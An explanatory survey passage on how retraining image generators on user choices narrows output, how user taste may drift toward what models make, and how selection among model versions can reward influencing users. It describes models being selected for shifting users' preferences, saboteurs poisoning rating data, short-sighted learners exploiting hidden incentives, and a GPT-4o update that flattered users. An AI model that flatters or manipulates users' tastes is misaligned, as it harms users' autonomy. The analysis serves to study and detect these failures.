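In Ferbach and colleagues' model of one round, the generator makes $K$ images and a user picks one. The chance of picking an image is proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is its reward, so with two images this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The developer then trains the next generator on the picks alone. If training reproduces them exactly, the probability of each image changes as follows:

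$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,H(x), \qquad H(x) = K\;\mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(x \text{ is picked})\big]$$

The chance that $x$ is chosen depends on the other $K-1$ images shown, so $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the images the generator might produce for those places. $H(x)$ is above 1 for images that are chosen with probability greater than $1/K$, and these become more common after retraining. As $K$ grows, $H(x)$ approaches $e^{r(x)}$ divided by the average of $e^{r}$ over the generator's images.

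An invented app produces two types of image in equal numbers. Users' taste is 0.6 for the first type and 0.4 for the second. Multiplying these by a *choice sharpness* of 5 gives rewards of 3 and 2, so a user who sees one image of each type picks the first 73% of the time. If users choose from very large sets of images, each round of retraining multiplies the odds of the first type by $e^1 \approx 2.72$, and its share rises to 73%, 88% and 95% over three rounds. If they choose from pairs, as in most of the apps described earlier, its share rises to 62%, 72% and 82%.

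Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^{r(x)}$ goes up every round:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}\big[e^{r}\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p_t}\big[e^{r}\big] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}\big[e^{r}\big]}{e^{r_*}}$$

Here $r_*$ is the highest reward among images the starting generator can produce. In the two-type example with very large choice sets, the average reward starts at 13.7. The theorem guarantees that it will be at least 15.7 after one round, and it actually rises to 16.7. The gain is large when images differ a lot in reward and shrinks as their rewards become similar. In the long run, the average reward reaches its maximum and the variance falls to zero.

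They also prove that if the starting generator makes top-scoring images with positive probability, the process ends with a generator that makes only those images, in the same proportions to one another as at the start. Variety can therefore survive among images that users like equally, but selection alone can't produce a kind of image that the first generator never made.

Retraining a model on the images users choose is closely linked to reinforcement learning, although it never computes a reward. With very large choice sets, $t$ rounds of retraining produce exactly the generator that maximizes reward with a penalty of $\beta = 1/t$ for moving away from the starting model. The equivalent penalty therefore weakens with each round. Ten rounds match one reinforcement learning run with a penalty of 0.1, and twenty match one with a penalty of 0.05.

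Ferbach and colleagues tested retraining on selected images with a small flow-matching generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. Each round, the generator made 50,000 images, and the program used a reward to select 2,500 of them for training. When the reward was a classifier's estimate of how likely an image was to show an airplane, the output collapsed toward airplanes within ten rounds.

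In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its top prediction. This reward did not directly depend on the picture's subject, but some subjects are easier to classify than others, and the class shares grew steadily more uneven. Similarly, if users of an image app vote for crisp lighting, night scenes may become rarer even though nobody dislikes them.

### Mixing in reference data

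A developer can slow this narrowing with *reference data*, training data from a fixed outside source, mixed in with the images that users chose. If $\eta$ is the share of training images that users chose, the update becomes

$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \eta\,p_t(x)\,H(x)$$

When users choose one image out of $K$, their choices can make an image at most $K$ times as common. If the generator starts out matching the reference data and $\eta K$ is below 1, where $\eta$ is the fraction of training images chosen by users, no image can ever become more than $(1-\eta)/(1-\eta K)$ times as common as it is in the reference data. If users choose from pairs and their choices make up a quarter of the training images, that limit is 1.5. Such a limit exists only if reference data makes up more than half of the training images when the app shows pairs, or more than three quarters when it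 shows four images.

Ferbach and colleagues prove a bound of this kind and show that the average reward still ends up higher than in the reference data. In their CIFAR-10 test with two-thirds real photographs, the ten classes stayed roughly equally common while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, find that the same threshold, $\eta < 1/K$, guarantees a single final outcome wherever the generator starts. A small change in users' rewards then changes that outcome only slightly. Without reference data, a small change can determine which type of image takes over. If users' tastes for two types are 0.501 and 0.499, the first eventually takes over completely, and if the values are swapped, the second does.

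### Raters who disagree and raters who cheat

Whether differences between users preserve variety depends on the kind of difference. Zhao and colleagues add independent random noise to each judgment. If this noise is equally strong for every image, it doesn't change which images win in the long run, and without reference data the output still narrows to those images.

Lasting groups with opposite tastes can have a different effect, as Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, show. In their model, a share $q$ of the choices follows one reward function and the rest follows another. With very large choice sets,

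$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\left(q\,\frac{e^{r_1(x)}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r_1}]} + (1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_2(x)}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r_2}]}\right)$$

Each group chooses from the images the generator currently produces. When the images one group likes become rare, that group's choices concentrate on the few that remain, and retraining on those choices makes them more common again. If the two groups' favourites are distinct enough, the output settles on a mixture of both without any reference data.

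Suppose 60% of choices come from people who prefer vivid pictures and 40% from people who prefer muted ones. If each group picks its favourite type over the other 99% of the time, the equation gives an output that is 60% vivid. If each group picks its favourite only 73% of the time, the output is 72% vivid. At that rate, a minority's pictures would vanish if it made less than 27% of the choices. So whether a small group's pictures stay in the output can depend on how strong its preference is.

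In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) consider a loop in which the model's owner also filters the images that the public chooses among, much as Midjourney's staff select the pictures for its rating rounds. They prove that no such loop can simultaneously preserve diversity, give the owner and the public equal influence, and make the result independent of the starting generator.

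Some raters may also choose dishonestly. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that hires people to choose badly on a rival's platform. Their update has the same form as the one for two groups, with the saboteurs' aims as the second reward function, so a saboteur has the same effect as an honest user with opposite tastes. A developer who tries to filter out saboteurs therefore has trouble telling them from honest users, and Wei and Zhang warn that removing unusual votes could also remove those of minorities.

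They prove that the average reward keeps rising if the saboteurs' rewards are positively correlated with everyone else's. If the correlation is negative, the reward is no longer guaranteed to rise, and in a CIFAR-10 simulation it fell. The simulated users ranked the ten image classes, with airplanes first. When an attacker flipped 20% of the recorded comparisons, chosen for maximum effect, the generator ended up making mostly images from the classes users liked least. Flipping a random 20% did less damage, and the results varied from run to run.

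Adding real photographs didn't solve the problem, because the class shares moved toward those in the photographs rather than toward what users wanted. Reference data can limit how far a generator strays, but it contains no information about which images the honest users would have chosen.

### When taste follows the output

Everything so far assumes that tastes stay the same. Wei and colleagues let them move. They describe each image by a list of features $v(x)$, and users' taste by a list of weights $w_t$. The reward is the match between the two, $r_t(x) = w_t \cdot v(x)$, multiplied by the choice sharpness $\tau$ when users choose. The generator and users' taste then change in turn:

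$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \eta\,p_t(x)\,H_t(x)$$

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\rho)\,w_t + \rho\,\bar v(p_{t+1})$$

$H_t$ is the same selection factor as before, computed with the current taste. $\bar v(p_{t+1})$ is the average features of the new generator's images, and $\rho$ is the drift rate. With $\rho = 0.1$, taste moves a tenth of the way toward those average features each round.

In the two-type example, the average features are just the two types' shares. The first round goes as before, because users choose with their original taste, and the first type reaches 73%. Taste for it then becomes $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.73 = 0.613$, and taste for the second type falls to 0.387. The gap has grown from 0.2 to 0.226, so the next round multiplies the odds by $e^{5 \times 0.226} = 3.1$ instead of 2.72. Without reference data, three rounds go like this:

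| Round | First type, fixed taste | First type, drifting taste | Drifting taste for first and second type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.60, 0.40 |
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 0.61, 0.39 |
| 2 | 88% | 89% | 0.64, 0.36 |
| 3 | 95% | 97% | 0.67, 0.33 |

The output barely differs between the two cases, but users' preferences have changed. Someone who picked the first type of image over the second 73% of the time at the start would now pick it 85% of the time, although no step of the training rewarded this change.

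Drift moves users' taste toward whatever the generator makes, so it strengthens a preference only when the output is more lopsided than the taste. It can also reverse the long-run result. Suppose 90% of the generator's images are initially of the first type, although users slightly prefer the second, by 0.52 to 0.48. If taste is fixed, the first type's share falls every round, reaching about half after eleven rounds. If taste drifts at a rate of 0.1, the share dips to 88%, but by then users have come to prefer the first type, and its share climbs back to 90%, 94% and 98%.

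Wei and colleagues call the long-run result *winner lock-in*. Without reference data, the process can end at any single image, with the generator making only that image and users' taste matching it exactly. They prove that the process converges to such an endpoint if it starts close enough. With two types of image, close enough means that the first type already makes up more than 87.5% of the output and that users' taste for it is at least 0.82, if the two tastes add up to 1.

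The two-type example starts far outside this range and still locks in, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example that started at 90%, users slightly preferred the second type, but the first type won. This makes the paper's summary that any item with even a slight advantage under the current reward eventually dominates too strong.

The drift rule is based on the assumption that people move only toward what they see, but studies of exposure to paintings found that seeing more of something can raise or lower liking for it. Reversing the drift in the two-type example, so that users move away from the average image at the same rate, changes the outcome. The first type then peaks at 94% in the fourth round and falls below half by the eighth.

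### A single outcome that forgets the original taste

With enough reference data, Wei and colleagues prove, the generator and users' taste converge to one equilibrium wherever they start. The condition is

$$\eta\,(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, \qquad L_p = 2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau}), \qquad L_w = 2\tau e^{4\tau}$$

The constants limit how strongly the next generator can respond to a change in the current generator or in taste. They grow very quickly as choice sharpness increases. At a sharpness of 5, which Wei and colleagues use in their main experiments, the condition holds only if users chose fewer than one in ten billion of the training images.

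A real system may need far less reference data than that. In the two-type example, with reference data split evenly between the types and very large choice sets, a direct calculation shows that a single equilibrium exists when users chose less than about 29% of the training images:

| Reference data | Long-run share of the first type, with drifting taste |
|---|---|
| None | 100% or 0%, depending on the start |
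| 50% | 73% or 27%, depending on the start |
| 90% | 50% |

At any equilibrium, users' taste equals the average features of what the generator makes. If there is only one equilibrium, users' initial taste has no effect on the final result, which depends on the reference data, how much of it there is and how sharply people choose. In the example with 90% reference data, users who initially preferred the first type end up liking both equally. If their taste had stayed fixed, the first type would have settled at 52.5%.

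Reference data prevents lock-in partly by shaping users' tastes. If the drift rule holds, a developer who chooses this data for variety is also choosing what users will come to like. That choice isn't neutral, though it may well be better than letting an accidental early lead determine their tastes.

### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Wei and colleagues tested the theory by retraining a flow-matching generator on CIFAR-10 for 20 rounds. In each round, the generator made 10,000 images, a program standing in for users chose 5,000 of them, and the team fine-tuned the generator for 1,000 steps. They set the choice sharpness to 5 and the drift rate to 0.01.

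When the simulated users started out liking only airplanes and the team used no reference data, airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to more than 95%. When the users started out liking only cats, cats came to dominate the output instead. With 90% reference data, drawn evenly from the ten classes, the shares stayed near 10% each in both cases. With 50% reference data, airplanes levelled off at around 50%.

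These results support selection as the explanation better than they support drifting taste. Users who like only airplanes can't come to like them more, so drift could only weaken their preference. Drift was also slow, since at a rate of 0.01, at least 82% of the original taste remains after 20 rounds. Wei and colleagues attribute the changes in output to the amount of reference data rather than to changes in taste. When they raised the drift rate to 0.3, airplanes came to dominate the output more slowly, because users' taste first moved toward the generator's still varied output.

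The result with 90% reference data follows almost entirely from arithmetic. If the generator reproduces its training data, the reference images alone keep every class's share between 9% and 19%, whatever the simulated users like. The users also kept most of their original taste, so the two runs can't show that tastes converge to a single equilibrium.

With these settings, the update rule predicts that airplanes should reach about 94% in a single round, but their share rose more slowly. One likely reason is that 1,000 fine-tuning steps don't make a generator match its new training data exactly. Another may be that only about 1,000 of the first 10,000 candidates were airplanes, too few to fill 5,000 places unless the program picked the same images repeatedly.

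The team reports one run for each main setting. It repeated a test with a different type of diffusion model three times, and the share of airplanes reached 58% to 59% after ten rounds each time. That model's images also became blurry, which users' tastes would not explain. A small language model retrained on news stories showed the same lock-in, with the share of sports stories rising above 90% in ten rounds.

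The main patterns therefore don't seem to depend on one type of model or on chance. But ten object classes only crudely represent the styles and subjects that people care about, and the same team wrote the formula that simulated the users. The experiments show that the loop can behave at least roughly as the equations predict, but they can't show that people's tastes drift in this way.

### Designing the reference data

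Wei and colleagues also asked how to protect particular kinds of image at the lowest cost. They required frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the output, and invented a price for each reference image, from 1 for an airplane or car to 30 for a frog.

The method is designed for the worst case, in which users choose none of the protected images. The reference data must then supply each protected class's full 8% of the training set. If reference data makes up a third of the training set, about 24% of it must be frog images, and the same is true for horses, ships and trucks. The four classes together need 32% of the training set, so the reference share can't go below 32%. For each possible share, a standard optimization program finds the cheapest mix that meets the targets, and the developer picks the cheapest result.

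The cheapest plan used 33% reference data, made up almost entirely of the four protected classes plus a few cars. The table compares it with reference data spread evenly over all ten classes, after 20 rounds:

| Reference data | Share of training set | Cost per round | Frogs | Horses | Ships | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 50% | 41,000 | 6.7% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| Even | 80% | 65,600 | 11.2% | 11.3% | 9.7% | 10.5% |
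| Designed | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% | 11.3% | 8.8% | 9.2% |

The designed data met all four targets and cost a third less than the only even mix that did. That comparison somewhat favors the designed data, because the team tried the even mix at only two sizes. Interpolating between them suggests that an even mix making up about two-thirds of the training set would also have met the targets at a cost of roughly 54,600, reducing the saving to about a fifth.

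The design protects only what the developer lists. The list left out birds, cats, deer and dogs, so nothing stopped those classes from disappearing. In a test with news stories, world news ended at 14% of the output instead of the intended 15%, although the team had raised the target in its calculations to allow for the language model's imperfect learning.

### Telling drift from pursuit

In the two-type app, the developer only trains each generator to imitate users' latest picks. Even so, one type grows from 50% to 97% of the output, and users come to like it more. Their average liking for the images they see rises from 0.50 to 0.66, compared with 0.59 if their taste had stayed fixed. An outsider would see the pattern we would expect from a generator that cultivates a taste in order to benefit from it.

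*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) suggests a test for whether a system is trying to influence something or does so only incidentally. The test is based on the paper's definition of an agent, which is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

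The test has to cover the training process as well as the finished generator, because the generator's weights are fixed and only the process that retrains it can adapt. Similarly, a thermostat won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change.

The test needs care when applied to an image app. Suppose a developer simulated the whole loop twice, once with users who grow fond of what they see and once with users who tire of it. The two groups would vote differently, so the generators would end up different even if nothing was aiming to change users' tastes. A careless observer could mistake that difference for the adaptation that Kenton and colleagues mean.

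The comparison has to hold current votes fixed and vary only how taste will respond later. This works in Wei and colleagues' equations because the drift rate $\rho$ appears in the update for taste but not in the update for the generator. From a 50:50 start with tastes of 0.6 and 0.4, 73% of the next generator's images are of the first type, whether users will grow fond of that type, tire of it or stay the same.

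A developer could test a training process by giving it two sets of records. Both would contain the same current choices, but past liking would rise after exposure in one set and fall in the other. A process that imitated the current choices would produce the same generator from both sets, apart from chance differences in training. A process that optimized next month's ratings could produce different generators, because showing more of a style would raise later ratings if people come to like it with exposure.

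Another sign to look for is a short-term sacrifice in ratings. Wei and colleagues prove that selection always favours images with a higher current reward. In the example that started at 90%, the first type became less common in the round when users slightly preferred the second, and recovered only after their taste had changed. A generator optimizing for a change in taste might have made more of the first type from the beginning, even if its ratings were worse for a while.

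To check whether a generator is pursuing later rewards by shifting users' taste, a developer would need to compare each change in the generator with votes collected before the change. A style that was less popular in those votes could also become more common because of reference data or training errors, so one such case wouldn't prove pursuit. Pursuit could also occur without favoring less popular styles, since the images users like now may also be the ones that shift their taste in the way that most increases later rewards.

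## How selection among model versions can reward influence

Developers train more versions of a generator than they release, so they have to choose among them. If they choose based on the ratings users give after months with each version, a version can be chosen because it changed its users' taste, even though its training rewarded only individual images.

Krueger and colleagues tested this in simulations by adding such a selection process to short-sighted learners, without changing their rewards.

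### Population-based training

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced the selection process that Krueger and colleagues used most. It was designed to tune training settings such as the learning rate, which is the size of each training step. A program trains many copies of a network side by side, each with its own settings, and scores them all after a fixed number of steps, called the interval. In Krueger and colleagues' version, the program then overwrites the worst fifth with the weights and settings of the best fifth, changes every copy's settings slightly at random, and resumes training.

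The losers receive the winners' weights as well as their settings, so selection acts directly on behaviour. The selection score can differ from the quantity that training optimizes. For example, Jaderberg and colleagues used the method on GANs and selected them by an automatic score for generated images. That score didn't include users' reactions, so selection couldn't reward a GAN for changing anyone's taste. But a developer could select by live ratings instead.

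### The prediction test

In Krueger and colleagues' first test, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both are zero on average and the loss is the squared error, so the best guess for each is 0. But whenever the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly 0 at the next step, which makes it easy to predict.

A guess of 0.51 adds about 0.26 to the expected loss now and removes $\sigma^2$ from the next step's loss, where $\sigma^2$ is the first number's usual variance. If $\sigma^2$ is larger than 0.26, a learner that always guesses 0.51 has a lower loss over time than one that always guesses 0. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't lead to this strategy, because each update lowers only the current loss, which moves the guess toward 0.

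Population-based training scored each learner on the last step of the interval. That step's loss reflects both the harm from the current guess and the benefit from the previous one, so learners that guessed high could score better. Ordinary learners passed the test, but learners trained with selection in a large population often failed it.

### A prisoner's dilemma against oneself

In the second test, the learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on what it chose the time before:

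| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 1/2 and lowers the next one by 1. A learner that always defects therefore gets −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues trained the learners with reinforcement learning that counted only the current reward, so the learners were supposed to defect. Cooperating is a failure because the learner gives up current reward for future reward that the designer wanted it to ignore.

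Without selection, the learners almost always learned to defect. With population-based training, many learned to cooperate, more often in larger populations (the sizes tested were 10, 100 and 1,000 learners) and with shorter intervals between rounds of selection. A large population is more likely to contain a few learners that happen to cooperate a lot, and selection can spread them. Shorter intervals allow more rounds of selection.

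The learners sometimes failed even when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example in which five learners all cooperate until one defects. The defector earns 1/2 while the rest earn 0, so the program copies it over one of the others. At the next step, the original defector earns −1/2 and its copy earns 1/2. If we follow the table further, both defectors then earn −1/2, the program overwrites them with cooperators, and within a few steps all five cooperate again.

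The same table shows that a lone cooperator among defectors would earn −1 while the defectors earned −1/2, and the program would overwrite the cooperator at once. Selection after every step therefore seems better at preserving cooperation than at starting it. In the real test, about half the learners began with a random leaning toward cooperation, so selection had some cooperation to preserve.

The team also replaced population-based training with an outer learner that adjusted the inner one to maximize total reward over the whole interval. This led to cooperation too, but only when the interval was longer than one step, so the failure isn't unique to population-based training.

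### A failure without selection

A short-sighted learner can also fail without selection. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues set it to ignore future rewards and to act at random 10% of the time. It still cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, and it failed in 10 of 30 runs in a larger set that included those five.

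The cause is a correlation between the learner's previous action and its current one, which are usually the same. Most defections therefore follow a defection and earn −1/2, while most cooperative moves follow a cooperative move and earn 0. When the estimate for defecting rises above the estimate for cooperating, the learner starts to defect. It earns 1/2 once and then −1/2 each time until the estimate for defecting falls and it goes back to cooperating. If its previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and it would learn to defect.

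In the failed runs, both estimates stayed near −0.07. According to the reward table, that means about 7% of cooperative moves followed a defection and about 43% of defections followed a cooperative move. Switches in the two directions must be about equally common, so cooperation should make up $0.43/(0.43+0.07) = 86\%$ of all moves, which fits what the team observed.

This failure required special starting conditions, in which the team gave the learner an invented memory of a defection that earned −1/2 and began the game as if the learner had just cooperated. Without such conditions, it always learned to defect.

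An image developer could make a similar mistake by averaging each style's ratings over several months. If users had already grown used to gloss in the months with the most glossy pictures, gloss's average rating would be raised by a liking that earlier glossy pictures had produced.

### The simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommendation site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top of the page, and the user clicks on something. Users of that type then become more or less likely to return, depending on how much they like the top article's topic, and their interest in that topic increases. The recommender is a small network that learns to predict clicks.

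The team ran 20 recommenders at a time, each with its own copy of the audience. In half of the runs, they selected for accuracy every ten steps by replacing the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate, without changing the settings. They repeated the comparison 20 times with matching random seeds.

With selection, accuracy rose faster. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Within a few hundred steps, each audience typically consisted almost entirely of one type of user.

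Every recommender in this simulation changes its audience because the team built the simulation that way. So the evidence that selection rewarded such changes comes from comparing recommenders of equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, those under selection shifted their audiences more than those without it, but below 60% they shifted them less. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong predictors can take advantage of the shift. The pattern appeared only when the user types started out about equally common and the audience's make-up changed faster than its interests.

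### Context swapping

To counter this effect, Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which moves learners between copies of the environment in a fixed rotation. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, no learner visits the same copy twice in that time. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates then loses 1/2, while the rival that next enters that copy gains 1, so selection disfavors cooperation.

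In both small tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary learners. It also prevented the Q-learning failure in every run. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping didn't work on the simulated news site. It made little difference to how much the audience changed under selection, and without selection it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues point out that the audiences become less alike, so a recommender suited to one may be wrong for the next.

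### How developers choose between versions

No experiment found so far has tested any of this on an image app, so applying it to one is an inference. Developers choose between versions at several points, and users' taste could affect only some of those choices:

| Choice | Likely evidence | How long users have seen the version | Who gains if taste shifts toward its style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which checkpoint (a saved copy from partway through training) to keep | Automatic scores, staff's own judgment | Not at all | No candidate |
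| Which training settings to use | The same, unless the developer tests on live users | Usually not at all | Usually no candidate |
| Which version does best on a public arena | Visitors' votes | A few images each | Any generator with a similar style |
| Which version wins an A/B test in the app | Each group's ratings and usage | Days to months | The version that group used |
| Which version to build on next | Ratings, sales, users' comments | Months or years | Versions with that style |

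Public evidence is strongest for arenas. According to Google's *How Nano Banana got its name*, the company put an unreleased image model on LMArena, as Arena was then called, to get early feedback. The post dates the search for a codename to late July, and Fortune's *OpenAI releases new image model* (2025) dates the model's release to August. LMArena describes such tests as a way for companies to learn what to release.

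Arena lets developers test several unreleased versions at once. It collects at least 1,000 votes on each version, unless the developer withdraws that version first, and shares the results privately. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private versions of Meta's chatbots on the site in the run-up to Llama 4. They argue that picking the best of many versions inflates that version's score.

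Luck alone can make one version look better than the others. With 1,000 votes against equally good opponents, a version's win rate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the best of 27 identical versions would appear to win about 53% of the time. Arena replied in *Our response* that this bias vanishes quickly. The site marks a newly released model's score as preliminary until enough fresh votes come in.

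Stability AI had its own users compare image generators. According to its *Announcing SDXL 1.0*, the model resulted from weeks of collecting preference data on images from experimental models, both on the company's Discord server and in outside tests. An earlier test version was available through AI Horde, a shared image-generation service. According to the blog dbzer0, that version returned two images for every request, each made by a different process, to collect data for improving the model.

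The most detailed account of how a company chooses a model version concerns a chatbot. OpenAI tests many small changes to training separately, combines the promising ones in a single candidate, and gives it to a small share of users. It looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons, and how they use the product. Before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

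That is selection on user feedback overriding other evidence. But people could have liked the flattery from the first reply, so the case doesn't show that selection rewarded a *change* in what they liked. For that, three things have to be true:

1. The developer scores a version after it has changed its users.
2. The version that caused the change gains more from it than its rivals do.
3. There are enough rounds of selection for the advantage to build up, and each new set of candidates inherits it.

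### Whether taste changes before the scoring

Most checkpoint choices don't meet this requirement, because nobody outside the company has seen the images yet. Arena tests barely meet it, because a visitor may see a codenamed generator's images only a few times before the test ends, alongside images from many other generators.

An A/B test can reward a model version for influencing users if it runs long enough for their tastes to change. OpenAI doesn't say how long its tests last, but usage patterns can include whether people come back, which is a delayed effect. Nobody knows how long the tastes of an image app's users would take to change, or whether they would change at all.

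Midjourney had users rank images from all its versions in spring 2025, clearly late enough for the older versions to have influenced their taste. Many of these users had probably used the older versions for months. If that made them fonder of the old look, the ranking would have rewarded the old versions for their influence. The old images may also have been more attractive, and we can't separate these explanations using the votes.

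Selection can also discard a version before its benefits appear. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes this weakness in the tuning of learning rates. Good hand-made schedules keep the rate high for much of training, but population-based training favours short-term gains and ends up with worse networks. Similarly, an image generator whose style lowered ratings for a month and raised them afterwards would lose a two-week test.

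The finding that shorter intervals make failure more likely doesn't carry over directly to apps, because in Krueger and colleagues' tests an action took effect at the next step, while a change in users' taste could take months. Short tests could still reward changing users' taste if the same users stayed with one line of versions from test to test, because each test's results would then reflect changes made during earlier tests.

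### Which version gets the benefit

Suppose version A's pictures get ratings 2 points lower than version B's, but seeing only A's pictures for a month makes users rate *every* picture 5 points higher. If each version has its own group of users, A ends up 3 points ahead. If all users see both versions equally often and the effect is half as large, both versions gain 2.5 points and A ends up 2 points behind. Pooling the users removes A's advantage by giving both versions the same boost, much as context swapping does.

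Versions are less likely to benefit equally when users acquire a taste for one style. Suppose B's pictures are muted, and seeing A's glossy pictures makes users rate only glossy pictures higher. With pooled users, A gains 2.5 points and B gains nothing, so A goes from 2 points behind to half a point ahead. Rotating users between the versions would reduce A's advantage but not remove it. Pairwise votes don't remove it either, because they also record users' preference for glossy pictures.

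Candidates for the same release probably look much more alike than A and B, so any one of them would have less of an advantage. If the developer trains all the next candidates on one pool of votes, they will also all learn to make the glossy pictures that users have come to like. Midjourney's shared rating rounds have this effect if the company trains on them in the usual way. According to Midjourney, the images in the version 7 round did not represent the coming model, so those votes didn't directly score candidates for release.

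Companies that test recommendation algorithms have studied a similar kind of sharing. They often train both versions in an A/B test on data from all users, so each version learns from the other's data. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error *symbiosis bias*. They found signs of it in a test on a large commercial recommender, where the new algorithm promoted recent content in some countries but not in others. In the other countries, users whose past viewing overlapped more with that of the test countries also engaged more with recent content.

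Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove that sharing data between the algorithms in a test can make the worse one win. Their example is an algorithm that never explores and always picks whatever has done best so far. On its own, it can get stuck on a poor choice forever. In a test with shared data, the other algorithm performs worse while it explores, but both use what it finds, so the algorithm that never explores looks better. They suggest checking whether overall performance falls as the apparent winner gets more users. If it does, the test has probably picked the wrong algorithm.

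Changing users' taste is like exploring when it means lower short-term reward for the model version that does it. If versions share data, the other versions benefit from the change without the lower reward, so selection favours versions that don't accept it.

The standard remedy for symbiosis bias would remove the protection that shared training data provides. Brennan and colleagues argue that an A/B test should measure an algorithm's effect on its own later data and suppress only its effect on its rival's. One way to do this is to train each version only on data from its own users. This shows more accurately what would happen if everyone used that version, but it also ensures that a version that changes its users' taste keeps the benefit. A developer who wants to know how satisfied people will be after a year can't easily avoid this problem.

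Li and colleagues say that companies often can't keep each version's data separate in practice, because each version would learn from less data and engineers would have to maintain two sets of everything for each of many simultaneous tests. But even if the developer pools the training data, people who see only version A's pictures for three months will give ratings that reflect any change in their taste. Reassigning users at random before each new test would spread them across the next candidates, which is close to context swapping.

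A personalization profile also shapes the images shown to the same person whose later choices update it, so any benefit from influencing those choices goes back to that profile. But a profile fitted to someone's past choices only imitates those choices. Selection would require someone to compare profiles, or methods of building them, by how users rated the resulting images months later. Midjourney hasn't described doing this, though users may do a little of it when they share the codes for profiles they like.

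### How many rounds there are

On the simulated news site, the audiences became uniform after a few dozen rounds of selection, one every ten steps. Image generators get new versions far less often. According to Fortune, Google released Nano Banana in August 2025 and Nano Banana Pro on November 20. OpenAI released a new image model that December, and Willison (2026), in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, reports another release on September 8, 2026. Midjourney's recent point releases came twelve weeks apart.

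A rough calculation shows why the number matters. Suppose a developer picks the best of four candidates each round. The candidates' effects on taste change their later ratings by a typical 0.5 percentage points (one standard deviation), while image quality and chance together account for 2 points. The winner's effect on taste will then be worth only about 0.12 points more than average:

$$1.03 \times \frac{0.5^2}{\sqrt{0.5^2 + 2^2}} \approx 0.12$$

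The 1.03 is how many standard deviations the best of four random draws lies above the mean. If the next candidates fully inherit the winner's effect and vary as much as before, the gain adds up to half a point after four rounds and nearly four points after thirty. With 27 candidates per round, the gain roughly doubles. In this example, selection mostly rewards better pictures or luck.

These figures are invented, and counting releases may underestimate the number of selection rounds. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and each one combined many changes that it had tested separately. Developers of image generators may also run many internal tests between releases. But weekly tests leave little time for anyone's taste to change, and three-month tests allow only four rounds a year. An automated system that kept hundreds of versions running on fixed groups of users could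 avoid this limit, but there is no public evidence that any image developer runs one.

### The company's incentive and the generator's

A company can want to shape its users' taste for ordinary commercial reasons. Suppose its staff notice that subscribers who have grown fond of the house style rarely cancel, and they decide to keep that style in the next model. They don't need repeated rounds of selection, because they can foresee the effect and act on it the first time.

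Selection can reward a generator for influencing users' taste even if nobody foresees this. Versions whose images shift taste score better later. The developer builds on them without knowing why they scored better, perhaps believing that they made nicer pictures, and later versions inherit the tendency.

Unnoticed selection and deliberate design can produce the same glossy portraits, but they call for different remedies. Reshuffling the test groups makes it harder for a version to win by changing users' tastes, but it does nothing about a manager who wants loyal customers. A rule against designing for attachment would do little about selection that nobody has noticed.

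Selection can succeed without producing a generator that looks ahead. In the prisoner's dilemma test, each learner's own training kept pushing it toward defecting, but repeated copying of the winners kept cooperation common. An image generator selected this way could likewise have been trained only on single images, and it might shift users' taste because the versions it descends from did so and won.
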